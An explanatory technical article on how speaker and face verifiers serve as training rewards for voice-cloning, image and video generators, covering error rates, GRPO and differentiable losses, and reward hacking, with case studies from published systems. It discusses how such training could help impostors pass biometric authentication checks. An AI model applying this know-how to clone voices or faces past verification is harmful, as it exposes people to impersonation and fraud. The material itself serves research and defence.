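# Biometric verifiers as training rewards for generative models, and the spoofing risk this creates

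## How biometric verification works and how generators are trained on a reward

Biometric verification automatically checks whether someone is who they claim to be, using physical or behavioural traits such as voice, face, fingerprints or handwriting. Banks, border agencies and phone makers use it. It relies on a verifier, a model that compares two biometric samples and scores how likely they are to come from the same person.

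Verifiers are also used outside authentication to develop generators, which are models that produce speech, images, video or handwriting, often in the likeness of a given person. Developers need an automatic measure of how good the likeness is, and a verifier's score provides one. Many developers also train the generator to raise that score, because they want a podcast voice to stay the same from one sentence to the next, or a face to stay the same when the person in a video turns around. An impostor trying to fool an authentication system also wants a high score. How much the training helps an impostor depends on how such systems reach their decisions and which other checks are used alongside the verifier.

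### From enrolment to decision

A bank that recognises its customers by voice might enrol a new customer by recording a few sentences. A neural network turns the recording into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, which the bank stores as a reference. The network has learned from many other speakers to produce embeddings that are close together for recordings of the same person and far apart for recordings of different people. When somebody later calls and gives the customer's name, the same network turns the call into a second embedding, and the system compares it with the reference. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides voice authentication into training, enrolment and recognition. Face systems go through the same stages.

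The length of the list depends on the network. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker verifier, produces 192 numbers per utterance in *Beyond Short Segments* (2026). To compare two such lists, most systems treat them as arrows in a space with that many dimensions and take the cosine of the angle between them. For embeddings *a* and *b*, *ReDimNet2+* (2026) gives the formula as

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

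The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out the lengths of the arrows. The resulting similarity score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Two recordings of one person almost never get a similarity score of exactly 1, because microphones differ and voices change from day to day. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for online authentication, give this variation as the reason a system needs a threshold, the similarity score above which it accepts a claim of identity. The verifier's only contribution to the decision is whether the score exceeds the threshold.

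Work on generators often uses the same few verifiers. For voices, they are ECAPA-TDNN, ERes2Net, CAM++ and verifiers built on WavLM, a general speech model trained on unlabelled audio. ECAPA-TDNN uses attention to weigh the parts of an utterance that best distinguish speakers. ERes2Net and CAM++ are both speaker-embedding networks. Some developers of Chinese and English speech generators use ERes2Net as a reward, and developers also use CAM++ to sort raw recordings by speaker. For faces, the usual choice is ArcFace, which is trained to increase the angles between the embeddings of different people.

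### False acceptance, false rejection and the equal error rate

A verifier can reject the right person, which is a false rejection, or accept the wrong one, which is a false acceptance. (Standards that count single comparisons use the terms false non-match and false match.) Raising the score threshold for acceptance can reduce false acceptances, but it can also increase false rejections. In an invented example, the enrolled customer makes five attempts, which score 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.43. Five other people try under the customer's name and score 0.52, 0.37, 0.29, 0.18 and 0.06.

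| Threshold | Customer's attempts below it | Other people's attempts above it | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 and 0.43 | none | 40% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.35 | none | 0.52 and 0.37 | 0% | 40% |

At a threshold of 0.50 the two rates are equal, so this verifier has an equal error rate (EER) of 20%. With a finite set of scores, the rates may never be exactly equal, in which case researchers use the threshold where they are closest.

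Real tests use far more scores. Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, ran publicly available verifiers on standard datasets. The voice tests alone used about 310,000 same-speaker pairs and a million pairs of different speakers. ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 0.9% on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube, and ArcFace had an EER of 4.4% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of face photographs. The smallest false acceptance rate a test can detect is roughly one divided by the number of wrong-person comparisons, so the five impostor scores in the example are too few to measure any rate between zero and 20%.

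Voice verifiers have improved greatly by this measure. On the standard VoxCeleb1 test, *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports an EER of 8.8% for i-vectors, an older statistical method, and 0.8% for ECAPA-TDNN.

The EER is a convenient summary, but hardly anyone runs a system at that point. Accepting one stranger in a hundred would be too risky for a bank, for example, so operators set the threshold high and put up with more false rejections. NIST asks for a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better. The ranking of verifiers can change at strict thresholds. In the face test by Ahmed and Imtiaz, an older verifier called FaceNet had a slightly lower EER than ArcFace (3.9% against 4.4%), but at a threshold that let through one wrong pair in a thousand, ArcFace accepted more of the genuine pairs (92.2% against 91.4%). The gap was much wider for voices. An older network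 called x-vector had an EER of 8.4% but accepted only 45.3% of genuine pairs at the strict threshold, where ECAPA-TDNN accepted 94.9%. Speaker-recognition researchers and the organisers of anti-spoofing challenges also report metrics that weight each error by how serious it is.

Test conditions can matter more than the choice of network. *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (2026) compared several verifiers, including CAM++ and ECAPA-TDNN, on deciding whether an utterance came from the user or a bystander. On production audio, the best configuration had an EER of 30.57%. An EER below 1% on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how the same kind of model will perform on short, noisy clips.

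### Why the usual false acceptance rate says little about fakes

All of these error rates are measured with impostors who make no attempt to imitate anyone. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies biometric products under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). The laboratory compares samples that volunteers gave under their own names with the references of other volunteers, then divides the number of acceptances by the number of attempts. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* calls these volunteers "zero-effort" impostors and says the resulting rate provides no information about how a system would behave under a dedicated attack.

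Other standards make the same distinction. ISO/IEC's international standard *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) excludes people who deliberately try to subvert the system from its scope. NIST applies its one-in-10,000 limit on the false match rate to zero-effort attempts. It allows biometrics only with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key, partly because the false match rate does not account for active impersonation.

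In the ten-score example, suppose a cloned recording of the customer's voice scores 0.70. At a threshold of 0.60, the bank accepts the clone even though its measured false acceptance rate is zero. That rate is correct, but it was measured only on five strangers speaking in their own voices.

Testers can also include fakes when they measure the equal error rate (EER). *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures* (2022) reports an EER of 2.46% for one voice verifier against ordinary impostors. That verifier's EER rose to 40.73% when the test also included utterances containing short segments of generated speech. Much of each altered utterance was still real speech, so the verifier was often correct to match it to the target, and the EER was highest where the generated share was smallest. The result shows that a verifier does not detect tampering, but it leaves open how a wholly synthetic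 voice would score.

For wholly synthetic voices, researchers often use the EER to measure the generator. A developer of voice cloning wants a high EER, although a bank would still want it near zero. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* that the EER is 0% if clones always score lower than genuine recordings of the same person, because some threshold then separates them perfectly. It is 50% if the scores of clones and genuine recordings overlap completely, because no threshold then does better than chance.

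### Verifier, spoof detector and liveness check

A verifier only measures resemblance, so a careful operator adds other checks. A full system may have three, each testing for something different.

- Verifier: does this sample come from the enrolled person?
- Spoof detector, which the literature also calls a countermeasure: is this sample genuine or artificial, whoever it resembles?
- Liveness detection, which standards call presentation attack detection: is a living person present at the sensor?

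These checks can give different answers. A stranger who speaks into the telephone in an ordinary voice is a live person producing genuine speech, so only the verifier has a basis for rejecting the caller. When someone plays a recording of the customer through a loudspeaker, the voice is the customer's, so the verifier has no basis for rejecting it and the liveness check has to catch the playback. If a cloned voice closely resembles the customer's, the operator has to rely on the spoof detector and the liveness check. In an injection attack, someone feeds a digital file into the system in place of the camera or microphone signal, so no one is in front of the sensor. Both FIDO Alliance and NIST treat the detection of such attacks as a separate matter.

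Researchers have also tried to measure speaker matching and fake detection together. The first challenge on spoofing-robust verification, in which systems must reject both other people and fakes of the right person, used three versions of the EER. *Baseline Systems for the First Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification Challenge* (2022) describes all three. One tests the target speaker against other people, another tests the target against fakes, and the main one pools both kinds of impostor. A system can do well against other people and badly against fakes, and the pooled EER alone would not show this.

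An identity reward is a training signal that rises with the verifier's similarity score between a generated sample and the reference person. It directly targets only the verifier's check. Any effect on the other two gates would be indirect, for example if the training also made the speech sound more natural.

### Training on a reward

Most generators first learn by imitation, training on a large collection of recordings or images to produce similar ones. This is effective, but it leaves errors that imitation does not correct well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that after this stage *SwanVoice*, ByteDance's speech generator, still misread difficult words and drifted away from the voice it was supposed to copy. They added a stage of reward training to address both problems.

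Training works much like trial and error. The generator receives a text and a short reference recording, and produces several spoken versions of the text, which differ because generation involves chance. A verifier, whose own parameters stay fixed, compares each version with the reference. Suppose four versions receive similarity scores of 0.52, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70 (again invented). The first two are below the average of 0.62 and the last two are above it, so the training algorithm adjusts the generator to make versions like the first two less likely and versions like the last two more likely. It repeats this with many other texts and voices.

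Subtracting the group's average score measures each attempt against the others in its group. Some voices score low however good the copy is, so without the subtraction, a good copy of a difficult voice would be treated as a poor attempt. A popular form of the method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also adjusts for how widely the group's scores are spread.

Developers of speech generators rarely reward speaker similarity alone. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) combines the score of a WavLM-based verifier with a speech recogniser's count of wrong words and an automatic rating of sound quality. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) combines the same three measures, with ERes2Net as the verifier. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) starts with word accuracy and a WavLM-based similarity score, and later adds a model that rates how realistic the speech sounds. SwanVoice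 rewards pronunciation and speaker similarity. Its developers also used a verifier, CAM++, before training to group the raw recordings by speaker.

The algorithm needs only the verifier's score. Li and colleagues at ByteDance update their model "without differentiating through the recognizers", so in principle the score could come from a human rater. However, the algorithm can only choose among versions that the generator already produces. *DMOSpeech 2* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such training can do essentially no better than generating many samples and keeping the best. If a small model produces nearly the same output every time, the algorithm has little to choose from. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every step requires complete samples.

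### Differentiable losses

The alternative is possible because the verifier is itself a neural network. The training program can use calculus to work out how much a slight change to each small part of a generated sample would raise or lower the similarity score. It passes this information, called the gradient, back through the verifier and into the generator, then adjusts the generator's parameters in the direction that raises the score. A training objective that permits this is called a differentiable loss. Unlike reward training, which only shows that one version was better than another, a differentiable loss also shows what to change.

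Many modern generators start from random noise and refine it over many steps. For a long time, it was difficult to train them by passing a reward's gradient back through every step, because this takes a great deal of memory and computation. *DMOSpeech* (2024) cut the number of steps in a speech generator from 128 to 4, which made it practical to train end to end on speaker similarity and word accuracy. In video, *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) limited the memory and computation needed by passing the gradient back through only the last few steps, where fine details such as facial features take shape.

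Terminology in this area is loose. Shen and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning and refer to a face "reward", but the gradient of ArcFace's similarity score reaches the video generator directly, so the reward is a differentiable loss by the distinction above. They considered GRPO but rejected it, arguing that videos generated from the same prompt are so similar that the model learns little from comparing them.

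*DMOSpeech 2* uses both methods. Its speech generator is trained on a differentiable loss that includes a speaker verifier. A separate component decides how long the sentence should last, and gradients cannot pass from the finished speech back to that decision. Li and colleagues therefore trained this component with GRPO, trying several durations and favouring those whose speech scored best on speaker similarity and word accuracy.

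With either method, the generator improves on what the verifier measures, which is not quite the same as likeness. Carbonneau and colleagues tested which properties of a voice they could recover from the embeddings of seven verifiers, including ECAPA-TDNN and WavLM-based ones. They could recover average pitch and voice quality well, but mostly not speech rate, the length of sounds or variation in pitch, although listeners use such habits to recognise people. The embeddings also responded to things unrelated to identity. When the researchers split one speaker's recordings into short and long files, the EER should have been 50%, since both groups came from the same person, but it was between 30% and 39%. When they added white noise as loud as the speech, the EER fell to 10% or less, which means the verifiers treated the noisy copies as a different speaker.

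These gaps allow reward hacking, in which a generator raises its measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a generator could raise its score by matching the background noise of the reference recording, but would gain little from getting the person's rhythm right. To limit reward hacking, developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from its state before the reward stage. Shen and colleagues found that without this penalty, their video model drifted from the original quickly and erratically. The penalty limits how far the generator can change to raise its score, but it does not fix the gaps in the verifier.

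## Speaker-verification scores as rewards in voice cloning

Voice-cloning systems generate speech in a particular person's voice. Many need only a few seconds of that person's speech, called the reference recording, to read out any text. Since 2024, several developers have added a training stage with an identity reward.

### Why developers reward similarity

A speaker verifier's score is the standard measure of a good voice clone. A common test comes from Seed-TTS, ByteDance's 2024 speech generator. The system under test reads new English and Chinese texts in the voices of reference recordings, plus an extra set of difficult Chinese texts such as tongue twisters. The test uses a speech recogniser to count wrong words and a WavLM-based verifier to score how similar each clone is to its reference.

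*JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), JD.com's report on its own speech generator, lists results for 17 systems on this test. On the ordinary Chinese texts, the six highest average similarity scores range from 0.790 to 0.810, so a gain of 0.02 would bring the sixth system level with the first.

A verifier also saves human work, because it can score many more clones than a panel of listeners could in the same time. *AuK Technical Report* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AuK, an open model that generates and edits speech. For edits such as changing a speaker's emotion, the team found no suitable automatic measure, so they had people rate the results and trained on 9,080 rated outputs. For cloning, they considered word accuracy and speaker similarity reliable enough to measure automatically. This somewhat overrates similarity scores, since Carbonneau and colleagues found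 that the embeddings of common verifiers contain little information about a speaker's rhythm.

### The loop, step by step

In *F5R-TTS*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent (2025) added reward training with GRPO to F5-TTS, an existing speech generator. For each text and reference recording, the generator produces several versions. A speech recogniser transcribes each version, and comparing the transcript with the text gives the word error rate (WER), the number of word errors as a share of the words in the text. A verifier from WeSpeaker, an open-source toolkit, scores each version against a genuine recording of the speaker. The reward combines the two results.

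Sun and colleagues write the voice part of the reward as

$$Reward_S=\mathbb{E}\left[SIM(emb_{gt},emb_{pol})\right]$$

Here *SIM* is the cosine similarity, *emb*<sub>gt</sub> is the embedding of the genuine recording, *emb*<sub>pol</sub> is the embedding of the generated one, and the symbol in front of the bracket stands for an average. The word part is one minus the word error rate. The total is a weighted sum of the two:

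$$Reward=\lambda_W Reward_W+\lambda_S Reward_S$$

GRPO then gives each version *i* a group-relative advantage, and makes versions with a positive one more likely:

$$A_i=\frac{Reward_i-mean(Reward)}{std(Reward)}$$

The four versions in the earlier example had similarity scores of 0.52, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70. Suppose the first three contain no wrong words, but the last gets a fifth of its words wrong. With equal weights on similarity and word accuracy, the rewards are 1.52, 1.60, 1.66 and 1.50. Their mean is 1.57 and their standard deviation about 0.064, so the advantages are roughly −0.78, 0.47, 1.41 and −1.09. Training discourages the last version most because it misread the text, even though it has the highest similarity score.

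A weighted sum does not always work out this way. If the last version had a similarity score of 0.90, its reward would be 1.70, the highest of the four, despite the misread words. Ma and colleagues designed AuK's reward to prevent this. They print the voice part as

$$R_i^{spk}=\cos(\psi(y_i),\psi(y_{ref}))$$

where *ψ* is the verifier's network, *y*<sub>i</sub> the generated version and *y*<sub>ref</sub> the reference recording. The formula is the usual cosine, but the program compares similarity scores only among versions without word errors. (It forgives Chinese homophones, which a recogniser can confuse even when the pronunciation is right.) A version that misreads the text gets no credit for its likeness. Ma and colleagues say this closes "a common reward-hacking path".

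JD.com's developers instead change the balance during training, weighting word accuracy more heavily at first and speaker similarity more heavily later. They found that the recogniser's score eventually fluctuates without improving much further, while the verifier still gives finer-grained feedback.

Inworld, the company behind the speech generator TTS-1, made a smaller change. *TTS-1 Technical Report* rescales the cosine so that it runs from 0 to 1, like the other rewards:

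$$R_{similarity}(p,c)=\frac{CosSim(embed(p),embed(c))+1}{2}$$

In this formula, *p* is the prompt, which includes the reference recording, and *c* is the generated speech. Inworld also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so its advantage is the reward minus the group's average. When four versions are almost equally good, their standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large advantages. Inworld's stated concern is that this scaling can bias training according to prompt difficulty.

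The loop suits some kinds of generator better than others. To make a version more likely, training requires the probability the generator originally gave it. Generators that build speech from a sequence of audio tokens, much as a language model builds text from words, assign a probability to every token. F5-TTS instead refines noise into speech, and at each step it predicts a single value with no probability attached. Sun and colleagues changed its last layer to predict the mean and spread of a bell curve, which supplies the missing probabilities. They presented this as the first successful use of reinforcement learning in a speech generator that does not work token by token.

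### From early experiments to common practice

Fu, Qi and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used a slightly earlier form of this idea in *ASRRL-TTS* (2024). They left the speech generators unchanged and trained a separate network to adjust the speaker embedding, the set of numbers describing the voice to produce. If only one reference recording was available, the network made small changes to its embedding. If there were several, it changed how much each recording contributed to a blend. The reward combined speaker similarity, sound quality and intelligibility so that a better likeness would not come at the expense of the other two. They report greater similarity than conventional fine-tuning achieved from the same few recordings.

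According to Sun and colleagues, ByteDance trained the Seed-TTS generator itself with rewards for speaker similarity and word accuracy, and tried three training algorithms. One was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which usually needs an additional network to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is simpler to run because it replaces that network's estimate with the average reward for a group of outputs. DeepSeek popularized GRPO with its language models, which developers at both Tencent and Inworld mention as an inspiration.

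By 2026, using a recogniser and a verifier together as rewards had become a familiar last stage of training. The systems below are examples and do not show what share of developers do this. Their similarity scores come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the systems.

| System | Developer | Verifier in the reward | Other rewards | Reported change in similarity | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
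| F5R-TTS (2025) | Tencent | WeSpeaker | Word accuracy | 0.689 to 0.730 | Audio samples |
| TTS-1 (2025) | Inworld | WavLM-based | Word accuracy, sound quality | Increase shown only as a curve | Training and modelling code |
| FlexiVoice (2026) | Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and Huawei | CAM++, as a yes-or-no decision | Emotion, then following instructions | Share accepted by CAM++ fell from 99.2% to 91.0% in one English test | Code and weights promised |
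| AuK (2026) | Ma, Niu and colleagues | Not named | Word accuracy | Final score 0.795, no earlier score given | Code and weights |
| JoyAI-Voice 2.0 (2026) | JD.com | Not named | Word accuracy | Final score 0.748, no earlier score given | None announced |
| One-shot personalization (2026) | Seoul National University and University of Seoul | Not named | None | 0.574 to 0.647 | None announced |

Without the three missing names, readers cannot tell whether the published similarity score comes from the verifier used in training or from a different one. In Inworld's training curves, the reward and the measurement both relied on a WavLM-based verifier.

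Verifiers also have other uses in these systems. Ma and colleagues used speaker verification to clean AuK's training data. JD.com's generator receives a CAM++ embedding that specifies the voice to produce. A system can thus use one verifier to select data or represent the voice, and another to supply the reward or evaluate the result.

### How much likeness the reward adds

In F5R-TTS, the reward stage raised the average similarity score on ordinary Chinese texts from 0.689 to 0.730 and lowered the word error rate from 2.01% to 1.48%. The unmodified F5-TTS, trained on the same data, had a similarity score of 0.698, so the change to the last layer had slightly reduced similarity before the reward stage. On difficult texts, the score rose from 0.666 to 0.711. When the experiment was repeated with a larger internal dataset, the score on ordinary texts rose less, from 0.726 to 0.754.

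These scores come from a WavLM-based verifier, while the reward used WeSpeaker, so the generator did more than learn to raise one network's scores. Sun and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of clones of ten speakers and found that reward training grouped them more neatly by speaker, but this adds little evidence because the embeddings came from WeSpeaker. They did not report a listening test, so it is unclear whether people would notice the improvement.

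Training data can matter as much as the reward. In JD.com's comparison, the published version of F5-TTS has a similarity score of 0.760 on the same Chinese texts, higher than either of Tencent's reward-trained versions. An identity reward also doesn't guarantee one of the highest similarity scores. JoyAI-Voice 2.0 has the fewest word errors in the comparison, but its average similarity score of 0.748 is well below the best, 0.792. Its developers acknowledge that the voice could be improved.

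Inworld trained three models with one reward each, for word accuracy, speaker similarity or sound quality, and each model improved on the measure it was trained on. A fourth model, trained with all three rewards, improved on all three measures. This suggests that a generator can learn to score better with a verifier without losing word accuracy or sound quality.

All of these systems train on many speakers and then clone voices that were not in their training data. *Beyond Fixed Targets* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts a separate copy of the generator to each person, using a single recording and its transcript. The generator is LLaSA-1B, an openly available model that produces speech token by token. Before adaptation, it could already clone a voice from a reference recording, with a similarity score of 0.574 and a word error rate of 3.7%.

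Training the model to reproduce the one recording, the obvious way to improve on this, made the results worse. Similarity fell to 0.536 and the word error rate rose to 18.2%, because the model often produced almost no speech. During training, a stop signal always followed the end of the recording, so the model also stopped there when the researchers later used the same recording as a reference.

With GRPO, the model instead read many different texts aloud, and the only reward was the similarity between each result and the person's recording. Similarity rose to 0.647, and the word error rate fell to 3.0% even though the reward did not measure word accuracy. Listeners rated the speech about as natural as before (3.87 against 3.83 on a five-point scale), but Park and colleagues did not ask them how much it sounded like the person.

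The study also tested a method that needs no verifier, in which the model learns to imitate, without the reference recording, its own behaviour with the recording. This method achieved nearly half of the identity reward's improvement in similarity, reaching 0.609 with no change in word error rate, and trained about eight times faster. The similarity scores in the test come from ECAPA-TDNN, but Park and colleagues do not name the verifier used in the reward. If it was the same network, that might explain part of GRPO's remaining advantage.

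### Rewarding a yes-or-no decision

A similarity score rewards every small improvement in likeness, which is a problem when the speaking style is supposed to change. *FlexiVoice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that takes the voice from a reference recording and the speaking style from a written instruction. Before reward training, if a user supplied a sad recording and asked for a happy delivery, the generator tended to copy the sadness along with the voice.

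The researchers therefore trained on such conflicts with two rewards. An emotion recogniser estimated the probability that the speech expressed the requested emotion, and a verifier checked that the speaker was still the same. They standardised the two rewards separately and added them:

$$A_{emo}^i=\frac{r_{ser}^i-mean(r_{ser}^i)}{std(r_{ser}^i)}+\frac{r_{sv}^i-mean(r_{sv}^i)}{std(r_{sv}^i)}$$

The emotion reward *r*<sub>ser</sub> is a continuous value between 0 and 1. For the speaker reward *r*<sub>sv</sub>, the team compared a continuous similarity score from a WavLM-based verifier with a binary decision from CAM++, which gave a reward of 1 if it classified the two voices as the same speaker and 0 if not.

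The yes-or-no signal clearly improved results in the tests that combined an emotional instruction with a reference voice. With the continuous score, results stayed about the same or got worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the rewards. People change their pitch, pace and volume when they express emotion, and the WavLM-based embedding also responds to these changes. A convincingly happy version of a sad speaker therefore got a high emotion reward but a low similarity score. With the yes-or-no signal, the voice could change as long as the verifier still accepted it.

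The comparison has a weakness, because the verifier changed along with the type of signal. CAM++ might simply be less sensitive to emotion than the WavLM-based network. A fairer test would use the same verifier with both types of signal.

The yes-or-no signal is the same kind of acceptance decision that an authentication system makes when it compares a similarity score with its threshold. Suppose CAM++ accepts three of four versions. The average speaker reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted version gets an advantage of about 0.58 from this part of the reward and the rejected one gets −1.73. Training then pushes the generator away from speech that the verifier rejects. If CAM++ accepts all four, they all get the same speaker reward, so it has no effect on the generator.

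A yes-or-no reward encourages the generator to pass the verifier's threshold but not to score any higher. An impostor would also need only to pass, whereas a developer who wants a better benchmark result benefits from every additional hundredth. The yes-or-no reward is therefore closer in form to an impostor's goal than the continuous score is, although it does less to encourage a closer likeness once the verifier accepts the voice.

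In this case, the acceptance rate fell. On English texts with a neutral reference recording, CAM++ accepted 99.2% of the generator's output before the additional training and 91.0% afterwards, while the share of utterances with the requested emotion rose from 58.8% to 89.4%. The generator already imitated voices closely before this training, and the speaker reward mainly limited how far the emotional training could move it away from the reference voice. These figures cover all the stages of additional training, so they do not show the effect of the speaker reward alone.

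### When the reward destabilises training

Adding speaker similarity to the reward can also go badly wrong. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) developed a Korean speech generator for call centres at Channel Corporation in Seoul. They started from LLaSA-1B, trained it on Korean speech and fine-tuned it on one woman's side of customer conversations. Their reward initially combined the character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words, with a related likelihood measure.

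This reduced errors but made the speech monotonous. To restore some variation, the team added a speaker-similarity reward. They tested each version on 50 call-centre utterances and had 27 people choose the recording they preferred from each pair, without knowing which system had produced it. The votes determined each system's Elo rating, which is higher when listeners prefer the system more often.

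| Version of the generator | Character error rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 2.90% | 1150 |
| Rewarded for accuracy and likelihood | 2.20% | 754 |
| Speaker similarity added | 42.63% | 879 |
| Trained on human preferences instead (second round) | 3.60% | 1190 |

Similarity scores rose after the change, but in many utterances the generator kept going after it had spoken the text, which Shin and colleagues regard as partial reward hacking. The error rate of 42.63% also counts extra characters, so an utterance that contains the whole text can still have a very high error rate if it runs on. The figure therefore does not mean that almost half of the text was unintelligible. Listeners preferred this version to the monotonous one, though they liked both far less than the original.

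Rewarding speaker similarity was probably the wrong way to fix monotonous delivery. Carbonneau and colleagues found that verifiers mostly miss variation in pitch, which is what the speech had lost. The generator had also already been fine-tuned on a single voice, so there may have been little similarity left to gain.

Park and colleagues also started from LLaSA-1B and rewarded only similarity, yet their word error rate fell, so the experiment does not show that identity rewards are unstable in general. The two projects differed in language, amount of earlier training and reward design. Shin and colleagues combined their measures with a harmonic mean, which is pulled towards the lowest component, whereas Tencent and Inworld used a weighted sum. They did not test which of these differences caused the failure, but they attribute it to the reward design, not the training algorithm.

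The researchers' solution was to train the generator directly on people's preferences, without a verifier. In each round, people compared 200 pairs of recordings. After two rounds, the generator's Elo rating was 1190, slightly higher than the 1150 it had before any reward training. A third round reduced the character error rate further, to 3.30%, but the Elo rating dropped to 1064.

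## Face-recognition scores as rewards in image and video generation

A face verifier needs a close crop of a single face, whereas a speaker verifier can score a whole recording. The training loop for pictures therefore adds a step in which a face detector finds and crops the face. The rest of the loop works as it does for voices, with a reference photograph in place of the reference recording.

### ID-Aligner, an early version

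An early example is *ID-Aligner* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), from Sun Yat-sen University and ByteDance. It improves generators that put a given person into a new scene, such as walking a dog. These generators usually learn by reconstructing whole pictures, and the researchers argue that this does not explicitly teach them to capture a person's features. They added an identity reward:

$$R_{id}=\cos\big(FaceEnc(FaceDet(x_{gen})),\;FaceEnc(FaceDet(x_{ref}))\big)$$

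Here *x*<sub>gen</sub> is the generated picture, *x*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference photograph, *FaceDet* finds and crops the face, and *FaceEnc* is the verifier's network. The training loss is one minus this reward and is differentiable, although the paper calls the method feedback learning.

Generators that enforce likeness strictly can produce stiff poses and distorted limbs, so Chen and colleagues added a second reward from two other models. One was trained to predict which pictures people find more appealing. The other was trained to recognise malformed bodies, using examples they made by twisting human poses.

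In a test with about 20 portraits, the average similarity score rose from 0.739 to 0.800 on one generator and from 0.512 to 0.619 on a newer one. The pictures matched their text prompts slightly less well, which the researchers attribute to the stronger focus on identity. InstantID, a competing system that feeds the face embedding into the generator, scored 0.783 on the newer generator without any such reward. Ten users also voted it the best likeness, but it was less flexible. When asked for a person holding a glass of wine, it produced only a head-and-shoulders portrait.

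The paper does not name the verifier that produced the test scores, so readers cannot tell whether it was held out. It also lists FaceNet as the face detector and MTCNN as the verifier, presumably by mistake, since FaceNet is a verifier and MTCNN is a detector.

### Keeping a face the same through a video

In a video, the face has to stay recognisable while the person turns, speaks or jumps. IPRO, a method developed by Shen and colleagues at Alibaba, works with generators that turn one photograph into a clip. The first frame shows the person correctly, but small errors build up from frame to frame and the face drifts from the original. The problem is worst when the face is small and the movement is large.

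Ordinary training does little to prevent this drift because the generator learns to restore partly noisy versions of real videos, whereas in use it has to continue from its own imperfect output. In IPRO's reward training, the generator starts from pure noise, as in use, and ArcFace scores the faces in the resulting video.

The researchers also had to decide what to compare each frame with. Comparing every frame with the input photograph would encourage the generator to keep the same expression throughout. Instead, they collected the faces from all frames of a real video of the person and compared each generated face with the whole collection:

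$$R_{face}=\frac{1}{F'F}\sum_{i,j}\cos(\phi(\hat{x}_i),\phi(x_j))$$

In this formula, *φ* is ArcFace, *x̂*<sub>i</sub> is one of the *F′* generated frames and *x*<sub>j</sub> is one of the *F* real frames. The reward is the average similarity over all pairs of a generated face and a real one. A generated face scores highest when its embedding points in the average direction of the real faces' embeddings, so copying one particular frame has no special advantage.

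Rewarding each frame for resembling the one before it, a more obvious approach, added almost nothing in testing (0.696 against 0.694). If one frame has already drifted, this reward trains the model to carry the drift into the next.

Shen and colleagues tested three generators on 600 scenes with small faces, measuring the average similarity between the generated frames and the input photograph.

| Generator | ArcFace similarity before | ArcFace similarity after |
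|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's in-house model | 0.477 | 0.696 |
| Wan 2.2, smaller version | 0.379 | 0.546 |
| Wan 2.2, larger version | 0.578 | 0.694 |

ArcFace was also the reward, so these gains could partly reflect its weaknesses. For the larger Wan model, the team repeated the measurement with CurricularFace, a verifier not used in training. The score rose from 0.581 to 0.699, almost exactly the same gain as with ArcFace. This is good evidence that the generator did more than exploit ArcFace, although CurricularFace is only one additional verifier and may share some of ArcFace's weaknesses.

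Other ways of training the larger Wan model helped less. GRPO reached a score of 0.633, and adding a face-similarity loss to ordinary training reached 0.639. Replacing ArcFace in the reward with CLIP, a general image model, gave 0.610, but that comparison is biased towards ArcFace because ArcFace also did the scoring.

Automatic measures of general video quality barely changed. In a blind comparison of videos made from 50 photographs, 96 volunteers judged the reward-trained generators better at preserving identity. The reward covers only faces, and Shen and colleagues leave clothing and jewellery to later work.

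### Several people in one picture

When a picture contains two or more people, the program must also determine which face should resemble which reference. Generators often mix up people's features, for example by giving one person's hair to another or drawing two faces that both look like a blend. *UMO* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing every generated face with every reference and choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity.

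Suppose face 1 has a similarity of 0.6 to Anna and 0.5 to Ben, and face 2 has 0.3 to Anna and 0.4 to Ben. Pairing face 1 with Anna and face 2 with Ben gives a total of 1.0, and the other pairing gives 0.8, so the program chooses the first. It then rewards similarity within the chosen pairs and penalises similarity within the other pairs. The penalty discourages the generator from drawing both faces as a blend of Anna and Ben.

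Cheng and colleagues trained two existing generators, UNO and OmniGen2, in this way. They also introduced a measure of how well the generator keeps people apart. For each reference, it takes the two generated faces most similar to it, divides the lower similarity by the higher and subtracts the result from one. A higher value means less confusion between people. All scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

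| Generator | Similarity, one subject | Similarity, several subjects | Separation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 47.9 | 31.8 | 61.1 |
| UNO with UMO training | 80.9 | 69.1 | 78.1 |
| OmniGen2 | 62.4 | 40.8 | 62.0 |
| OmniGen2 with UMO training | 91.6 | 71.6 | 77.7 |

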